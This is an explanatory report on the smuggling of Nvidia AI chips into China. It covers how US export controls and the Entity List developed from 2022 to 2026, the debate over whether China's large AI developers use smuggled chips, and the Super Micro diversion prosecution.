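# Smuggled AI chips in China and the deterrent effect of the US Entity List

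## What the United States forbids and which routes are legal

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and an illegal trade has developed in response. Smuggled chips here are those that someone physically brought into China in breach of US export controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

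Who uses these chips is much less clear. The large developers that train China's leading AI models have an obvious use for them. Some are groups with business abroad (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent) and some are specialist labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu). But a company that used smuggled chips might be added to the US Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations that may not receive items subject to US export rules without a license. Observers disagree about whether fear of being listed keeps the large developers away from smuggled chips. Some of the disagreement comes from confusion about the law, because a Chinese firm can train a model on a chip that nobody may ship to China and still have broken no rule.

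### What the chips do and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers use them to train a model, or adjust its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the trained model for users, which is called inference. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a modern chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that a leading data center in late 2024 held up to 100,000 of them.

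Because chips differ so much in computing power, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, which measures how fast a chip does low-precision arithmetic without counting any speedup from skipping zeros. US regulators use a closely related score, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, the TPP listed in *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023). The older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third as much, so 400 smuggled A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's totals imply that a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5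 H100-equivalents.

### How the ban widened, 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created one new category for high-performance chips and another for computers and components containing them, and required a license to send either to China. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, including the design of nuclear weapons, and its surveillance of its citizens.

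The rule is a license requirement, not an outright ban. BIS announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, which means refusing them unless there is a strong reason to grant them. CSIS describes this combination as the real mechanism behind the word "prohibition". BIS can therefore allow exports of a chip by changing how it reviews applications, while the chip stays on the control list.

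The controls also cover chips made outside the United States, such as Nvidia's A100, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Foreign direct product rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, and the 2022 package included a new rule of this kind for advanced computing.

Nvidia responded within months with the A800 and H800, cut down to fit under the 2022 limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the test. According to Goujon and Kleinhans, the strictest control now covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters) of 5.92 or more. The density test was meant to stop buyers from wiring together many small chips to do the work of a few large ones. The A800 has the same TPP and density as the A100, so both tests covered it. These chip limits took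 effect on October 23, 2023. Until then, Chinese firms had been able to import A800s and H800s lawfully for about a year.

A second change in the same package got less attention but has caused more trouble. From November 17, 2023, BIS required a license for sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Before then, the control depended on the chip's destination, so it did not cover chips shipped to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore.

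Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Commerce imposed a license requirement on it too. According to Epoch AI, Washington lifted the restriction about three months later, in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The H20's later scarcity in China was therefore partly a result of China's own restrictions.

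### The rules as of December 2026

The H200, an improved relative of the H100, became eligible for an export license on January 15, 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to users in China or Macau, if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Licenses carry heavy conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

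Case-by-case review applies only to exports that start in the United States. BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships the same H200 to China from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's affiliate abroad. A firm in Shanghai therefore has a better chance of a license than its own subsidiary in Singapore.

Blackwell chips are well above the TPP limit. A B200, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, would score around 40,000 TPP, almost twice the limit. License applications for these chips still face a presumption of denial.

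In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the strongest chips into it. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Many exporters did not know whether the headquarters requirement still applied, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes industry-wide confusion. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement dates from November 17, 2023 and still applies. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

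The guidance added no requirement, although some of the press reported it as a new restriction. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese firms had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy chips legally, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them by one source's guess. "Legally" looks wrong, because as recently as January BIS had written that it was maintaining its presumption of denial for these buyers. An affiliate that bought Blackwell chips without a license in late 2025 therefore had no legal basis for the purchase, though it could plausibly claim to have been confused about the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in the same article, said BIS had to issue the guidance because it had not been enforcing the rule.

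BIS told "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR that, until further notice, they need not stop using chips they already have. It did not define "bona fide". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) interprets the statement as relief from General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on further dealings with items that someone exported without a required license.

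The latest change is the widest. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on November 19, 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it already binds exporters while BIS collects comments and may still amend it. Oddly for a BIS rule, the agency's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

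Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Diversion means that a chip goes to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared at its sale. Exporters do not need a license if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and they report the shipments.

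The other part concerns offshore rental, in which a Chinese company rents the use of chips in a data center outside China. For years this needed no license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. On this view, nothing was exported to China because the chips never moved there.

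The new rule narrows that opening by regulating how the chips are used. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, far fewer than a leading training cluster uses. Linked data centers count together, and the requirement also applies to an operator that takes on Chinese customers long after buying the chips. BIS reviews license applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media show their users.

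Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". A large offshore rental without a license may therefore still be within the rules in early December 2026 if it began before November 19. Older deals are not entirely safe, because BIS also asserted positions in the rule on the legality of past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions are good grounds for contesting them.

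### Five routes to Nvidia computing power

A Chinese company can come by Nvidia computing power in five ways, and their legal positions differ a good deal.

| Route | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Stock bought before a ban | Lawful if the chips reached China while exporters could still send that model: A800 and H800 until October 2023, H20 until April 2025 |
| Licensed purchase | Lawful with a BIS license; a realistic prospect for the H200 and weaker chips since January 15, 2026 |
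| Offshore rental | Generally lawful without a license until November 19, 2026; new rentals above 12 million TPP now need one |
| Purchase through a foreign affiliate | Unlawful without a license since November 17, 2023; BIS presumes denial |
| Smuggled chips | Unlawful for each model from the date its control took effect |

A chip's model name alone therefore proves little about whether it was smuggled. An H800 in China may be legal stock from 2023. A Chinese developer that reports training on H100s may have used machines in Malaysia that someone else owned. An H200 in China would have been hard to explain in 2025 but may well be there under license a year later. Blackwell chips inside China are the hardest to explain lawfully. Nvidia launched them after the 2023 limits were in force, so no lawful old stock exists, and a license would have had to overcome the presumption of denial. A Chinese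 company's use of Blackwell chips outside China is much weaker evidence of smuggling.

The 2022 rule covers transfers within China as well as exports to it. As worded, it allows a company that bought A100s in 2021, before the rule existed, to keep using them, but the company needs a US license to sell them to another company in China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal under Chinese law, which helps explain why dealers in China have advertised them fairly openly.

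Valid-looking export documents are also weak evidence that a shipment is legal. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. The documents appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said neither destination required a license at the time. According to the government, the shipments were illegal because their true destination was China, which no one had declared. The November 2026 rule applies the license check earlier, on the first leg of such a journey.

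### A ban on products and a list of companies

These chip controls all depend on what the item is, where it is going and, since 2023, where the buyer is headquartered, so they apply equally to Alibaba, a provincial university and an obscure start-up. The Entity List instead applies to particular organizations that BIS names, and its license requirement covers a far wider range of goods than AI chips.

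BIS has often used chip controls and the Entity List side by side, which makes them easy to confuse. In the October 2022 rule, it created the new chip categories and separately tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations listed between 2015 and 2021. BIS had listed four of them over supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear explosive work. In October 2023, it published the new chip limits and, in a separate rule, listed the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Goujon and Kleinhans read those listings as an attempt to slow China's leading designers of AI chips.

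BIS decides separately whether to list a company, so a company can break the chip rules without being listed, or be listed without breaking them. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary of BIS guidance from May 2025 by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that BIS may list a foreign party "even where no export violation occurs", for instance for training AI models for Chinese parties that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A developer that rents all its chips lawfully could therefore still be listed.

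A Chinese developer that is not on the Entity List already cannot buy Blackwell chips through ordinary channels, so listing it would not restrict those purchases further. But it could lose access to chips it can still get, including the H200, because an exporter applying under the January 2026 rule must certify that no control on that buyer prohibits the sale.

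## Three views on whether China's large developers use smuggled chips

A large developer might refuse smuggled chips for fear of losing access to the ones it can still buy legally. Some observers think large developers do avoid smuggled chips, and that these go to smaller buyers. Others think smuggled chips help sustain China's best models, and that the threat of being put on the Entity List is too weak to prevent this. Nvidia has argued since 2025 that large-scale use of smuggled chips is unproven, or impractical without its support. Most of these people are arguing about whether the United States should sell China more chips, so they often mention who uses the smuggled ones only in passing.

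### The large developers stay away

Nobody seems to have published this argument whole. Its parts come from several writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

The Information reported that in the year when Chinese firms could lawfully import the A800 and H800, these chips were so close to the banned originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites that reporting and asks, "Why smuggle when the legally purchased chips are good enough?"

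The chips that Chinese companies could lawfully buy got worse after October 2023, but the big groups found other sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent started preparing in 2024 for a possible ban on the H20. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that they aimed to buy a million H20s before US curbs arrived in April 2025. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, and the groups went abroad for training. TechSpot, relaying the *Financial Times*, describes Alibaba and ByteDance moving the training of their latest models to data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia while "staying within the letter of US export rules".

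The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), which holds the opposite view, gives a large example in an April 2026 report. It relays reporting that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200s, or roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Much smaller firms rent chips too. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

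Licensed purchases could in principle exceed smuggling. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, citing Reuters, says Washington has cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If all ten bought their full allowance, they would have about 750,000 chips. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025.

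The threat of listing is strong because most of these alternatives depend on staying off the Entity List. H200 licenses do, and Epoch AI notes that offshore rental is also subject to screening against sanctions lists. A group like ByteDance would therefore risk losing tens of thousands of lawful chips, along with its other American suppliers, to gain perhaps a few thousand smuggled ones. On this reasoning, it should refuse smuggled chips even if it thought it was unlikely to be caught.

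The known buyers fit this picture fairly well. Epoch AI infers from press investigations that much of the resale trade in China is small-scale. One vendor told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A broker known as William arranged a much bigger order, worth $120 million, for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. *The Wire China* traced the buyer in one American prosecution to a Hong Kong logistics company and, behind it, apparently to a Shenzhen firm that handles logistics for data centers.

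But a buyer of that kind may not be the final user. The *Financial Times* investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* describes a large dealer selling racks of B200s to "various data centre suppliers and other companies". A data center supplier could resell the machines or rent them to anyone, including a large developer. Court records that mention no large developer are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

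The deterrent is the least documented part of the argument. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats smuggling as a choice and outlines what affects whether and when China-linked actors would attempt it on a large scale. But no public account shows a large developer weighing the risk of being listed and turning down smuggled chips. There is also at least one sign that a large company has accepted legal risk. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, accuses Tencent of installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, which IFP thinks very probably broke the export controls. Those chips were not smuggled, and the accusation concerns how Tencent used them. Still, if the accusation is right, fear of US penalties did not make Tencent especially careful.

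### Smuggled chips sustain the best models

Saif Khan and Chris McGuire, who both served on the National Security Council under President Biden, state this view most bluntly. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) quotes their reactions after an unnamed senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. The official accused only DeepSeek, but Khan and McGuire both spoke of companies in the plural. Khan said that Chinese AI companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells" showed a "massive shortfall" of domestic chips, and that approving H200 sales would throw them "a lifeline". McGuire said that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating U.S. export controls", and so would not respect a license condition against using chips to support the Chinese military.

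The House committee argues that Chinese buyers and intermediaries turn to disguised shipments when lawful sales and foreign chip factories do not deliver enough computing power. Its reasoning starts with the limits of China's own production. US officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's best chip at the time was roughly comparable to the H100, which was by then an old design. China also had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

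Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, has made the most detailed case that the smuggled chips matter. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue from historical precedent and from the incentive to smuggle American chips, which are better and more plentiful. According to the summary by CNAS (2025), they estimate that smuggled chips could make up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent, and the median for inference is 6 percent. In *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald calls "eliminating the widespread occurrence of AI chip smuggling" a crucial first step if the United States is serious about outcompeting China. The estimates cover the whole country, so they don't show whether the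 chips are held by DeepSeek or spread across many smaller firms.

Others infer from the lengths smugglers go to that Chinese companies need the chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* quotes Leland Miller, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, as saying that such acts pointed to "enormous desperation within the Chinese tech industry". It also quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who named Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek as companies "looking for every chance to lie, cheat or steal". Such accusations rarely name the groups with business abroad, and the article gives no evidence from Mast that Alibaba or Tencent holds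 a smuggled chip.

The House committee concludes that "deterrence is failing". It argues that would-be smugglers know export crimes are hard to prove and enforcers lack resources, and that exporters know the law sets low caps on civil penalties. Two later reports suggest that US enforcement is even weaker. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites a source who alleges that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. In September 2026, Asia Times relayed an investigation which found that the American subsidiary of a Chinese server maker already on the Entity List had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips through a loophole in the list's rules.

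This is good evidence that smugglers and middlemen are not much afraid. It says less about the large developers, who have other things to lose. The committee's complaints about penalties concern the people who sell and ship chips, and it evidently thinks that listing a developer would hurt, because it asks BIS to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab. (The ground is their alleged copying of American models, not smuggling.)

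The committee is also more cautious about who uses the chips than its tone suggests. It writes that restricted computing power "may already be operating" inside China's leading labs, but names only DeepSeek in that passage. It describes Alibaba and ByteDance as renting computing power offshore. It then lists what China's AI industry could not compete without: imported chipmaking equipment, access to American chips through foreign cloud services, imported memory and capabilities stolen from American models. The list does not include smuggled chips, which would be a surprising omission if China's best models depended on them.

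### Large-scale use is unproven or impractical

Nvidia has claimed that nobody has shown diversion is happening and, separately, that diverted machines are a bad buy because Nvidia will not service them. It relied mainly on the first claim until early 2026.

In May 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic warned of "sophisticated smuggling operations" involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia called this "tall tales" and mocked the idea that people were moving "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in fake baby bumps, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. That same month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." His reasons, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), were that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two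 tonnes and that buyers monitor themselves carefully.

Two months later, the *Financial Times* undercut the argument from weight by reporting that Chinese dealers were selling B200s in racks of eight that weighed close to 150 kilograms and were about the size of a large suitcase. Nvidia repeated that there was no evidence of diversion. When The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" but promised to investigate any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). Nvidia declined to comment when Reuters published the administration official's account in February 2026.

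Nvidia had said there was no evidence of smuggling. After the Super Micro charges a month later, it instead told Axios that unlawful diversion was "a losing proposition across the board", because the company provides no service or support for such systems and because enforcement is "rigorous and effective".

The service claim is plausible. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in a single machine can halt the job. An operator who cannot get replacement parts, software fixes or help from the manufacturer's engineers will lose time, which is expensive on a cluster of this size. A large developer has more to lose from missing support than a small company that runs a finished model on one rack and can tolerate an outage.

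Buyers seem to have managed without Nvidia's help, at least for single racks. The racks that the *Financial Times* described came with the components and software needed to plug them into a data center, and some sellers offered to test them first. Buyers paid about 50 percent more than the average US price, which suggests they expected the racks to work. But a test before the sale does not show that thousands of such machines will run together for months. Large developers also differ in how much help they need. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $180 million on two data centers and owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. It may therefore be able to provide much of its own support.

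Huang dropped his denial before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. By then, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) had reported that US officials saw gaps in the company's checks on its customers. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether chips were being smuggled, through Megaspeed (a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips) or anyone else. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," Huang answered, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed "leakages" along a supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centers and cloud providers. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied in his earlier denials, when the smuggling was already front-page news.

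Nvidia has changed its position on whether smuggling happens but has not accepted blame. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. This is only his belief about what Nvidia believed, and it leaves out customers Nvidia never looked into. Caro raises the same problem, complaining that Nvidia built its business so that it did not have to know where its chips ended up. However, a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

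The written testimony also says that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is hard to reconcile with the March claim that enforcement was rigorous and effective. The testimony names no Chinese developer, and its admission that chips leak from the supply chain does not show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek has them.

Some writers who don't rely on Nvidia's claims also consider large-scale use unproven, but they draw the opposite conclusion about policy. The scale of the shipments was still unknown after Huang's testimony, according to *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), an EconoTimes report on an analysis by a Council on Foreign Relations expert who wants tighter controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better data on customers the US government "cannot know how China is using and abusing compute".

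### Five questions that divide them

1. How many smuggled chips arrived, and who holds them? A large total helps Khan and McGuire only if a good part of it reached the leading labs. Hundreds of thousands of chips spread over small data centers would suit the view that large developers stay away. Nvidia's argument about service also allows for a sizable trade, as long as few of the chips end up in big training clusters.

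2. What does a listing cost? Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have foreign businesses and many American suppliers, while a specialist lab may have little beyond its chips and its staff. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, so Zhipu can no longer fear being added. One answer may not fit all of these companies.

3. How good are the lawful alternatives? They looked excellent on paper in early 2026 and look worse now. The House committee reported that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but according to The Decoder not one chip had shipped under the US clearances, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking them. Since November 19, 2026, large new offshore rentals have needed a license as well. If fear of losing lawful chips is what restrains a developer, the restraint weakens as those chips become harder to get.

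4. Does Washington carry out the threat? A severe penalty that BIS almost never imposes may deter less than a mild one it imposes often. Prosecutions of brokers do not settle this, since a developer in Hangzhou may watch what happens to other developers and ignore the fate of middlemen in California.

5. What would count as proof? Khan and McGuire treated an unnamed official's statement as enough to speak of reliance, while Nvidia had dismissed similar press reports two months earlier. CSIS points out that a Chinese lab with illegal chips would have a reason to hide them, so its own account of its hardware cannot clear it. But secrecy cannot convict it either, because a lab with only lawful chips may also prefer not to say what it has.

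## How chips are diverted to China

Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them, and each company mainly checks the one it sells to, so it is easy to stay silent about where the hardware came from. In court cases so far, the smuggling usually began after a sale whose paperwork looked lawful.

### From Nvidia to the declared customer

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build them into servers, which usually hold eight chips each. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), customers buy these servers from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE, or through wholesale distributors and the resellers they supply. The few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. The resellers are numerous, mostly small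 and spread around the world.

On the longest route, Nvidia sells chips to a builder, which sells the finished server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the declared customer. Nvidia can easily check the builder, a big company it has dealt with for years, but it cannot learn from this sale alone who will own the server. The builder can check the distributor just as easily and still not know what happens two sales later. The reseller is the first company on this route to deal with the customer, and the one Nvidia and the builder know least about.

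Before a server leaves the United States, the exporter must file the shipment's details electronically with the government. BIS can read these filings, but they record only what the exporter declared, and even an honest exporter relies on what the buyer told it. BIS may also compare a filing with contracts, waybills and the receiving warehouse's records, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, it is unclear how systematically anyone does this. They rate document checks low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

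Usually nobody checks on a server after it is delivered. The customer can resell it or truck it across a border without anyone further up the supply chain learning of it. US record-keeping rules do not generally require a log of which chips are at a site. The exception is a BIS program for approved data centers, whose operators must keep inventories and report twice a year. At any other site, an inspector can compare the machines with BIS's records of past shipments, but those records show everything exporters ever sent there, not what should be there today.

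### What the seller has to know

BIS can fine a company for shipping a controlled chip to China without a license, even if the violation was an honest mistake. But as Avellar and Grunewald summarize the law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips, unless the companies had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

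The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true. Regulators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Under BIS's guidance to exporters, a seller must ask questions about any "red flag" in a transaction and may not "self-blind" by arranging not to receive the relevant information. Typical red flags are a buyer whose business has no use for the product, a buyer who will not discuss what the product is for, and a freight company listed as the final destination.

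Under the same guidance, however, a seller who has seen no red flag may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. The duty to ask therefore depends on information the seller already has, which for a typical order is a company name, an address and a signed end-use statement, all supplied by the buyer.

Sellers also have commercial reasons not to look further. Asking questions can lose them a sale, and if an answer is alarming, any later shipment to that buyer would be a knowing violation. Resellers tend to keep their customers' names to themselves so that suppliers do not approach those customers directly. The rule against self-blinding is supposed to remove the advantage of ignorance, but enforcing it requires proof that the seller was avoiding the truth and was not merely incurious. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was willful.

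False documents turn up in almost every prosecution, probably because a false end-user statement is evidence of what the defendant who wrote it knew. A dealer who sold to a thinly documented reseller without asking questions leaves much less evidence. The court cases therefore overrepresent people who lied in writing and are a poor sample of how diversion happens.

Foreign resellers are liable too, since under the EAR "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but the Justice Department needs an indictment, and usually an extradition, to imprison anyone. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing chips through a foreign company may be impractical without help from its government, because investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings.

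According to EconoTimes, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that a new compliance officer will report to Jensen Huang and the board. Three days later, Huang admitted to the Senate that smuggling happens. The officer can question server builders more closely, but will still depend on them for information about their customers.

### The Super Micro case

The biggest American prosecution concerns sales with no distributor or reseller between the builder and the declared customer. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

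The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers were often assembled in the United States, then sent to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. No one involved had a license for this.

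Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often mistake this total for the value of the servers the men smuggled. According to the announcement, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licensing, was due to take effect on May 15. The timing may be a coincidence, but a buyer who expected the rule to close this route would have had a reason to hurry.

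#### Three checks that failed

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. They had evidently questioned where a little-known company would put so many servers. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

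Liaw's position may have made it harder for the compliance team to insist, because if the charges are true, they were investigating sales that a company director was promoting. He had left Super Micro once before, in 2018, after an investigation by the board's audit committee, according to Fortune (2026). He returned as an adviser in 2021, became a senior executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the start of the alleged scheme at around October 2023.

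The company's auditors counted servers at a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, which at eight chips each would be almost 17,000 chips. Prosecutors say that the servers on display were non-working replicas and that the real ones were already in China. They say thousands of replicas were staged over the whole scheme. According to EconoTimes's account of the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

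On December 19, 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to inspect Company-1's purchases in an end-use check, which confirms that exported goods are where, and with whom, the buyer said they would be. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. According to the indictment, they used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from a law firm representing the buyer.

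All three checks depended on people with an interest in the result. The compliance staff needed the cooperation of the sales side, and the auditors needed Company-1 to let them in. Company-1 evidently knew beforehand when the Commerce officer would arrive. A matching serial number proved only that a label was in the expected place. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs, look for tampered labels and check the people they meet against a list supplied in advance.

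They still rate on-site inspections as highly effective, and the case does not really contradict that rating. A false lease costs almost nothing to make, but to get through the inspections the defendants allegedly needed a warehouse and thousands of replicas. Prosecutors now have a video recording from the preparations.

#### What Sun has admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. According to AsiaOne, he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes reports that the deal requires Sun to provide information and testify if they ask him to. He is under home detention in New York, two of his accounts at a Taiwanese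 bank are frozen, and a judge is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027.

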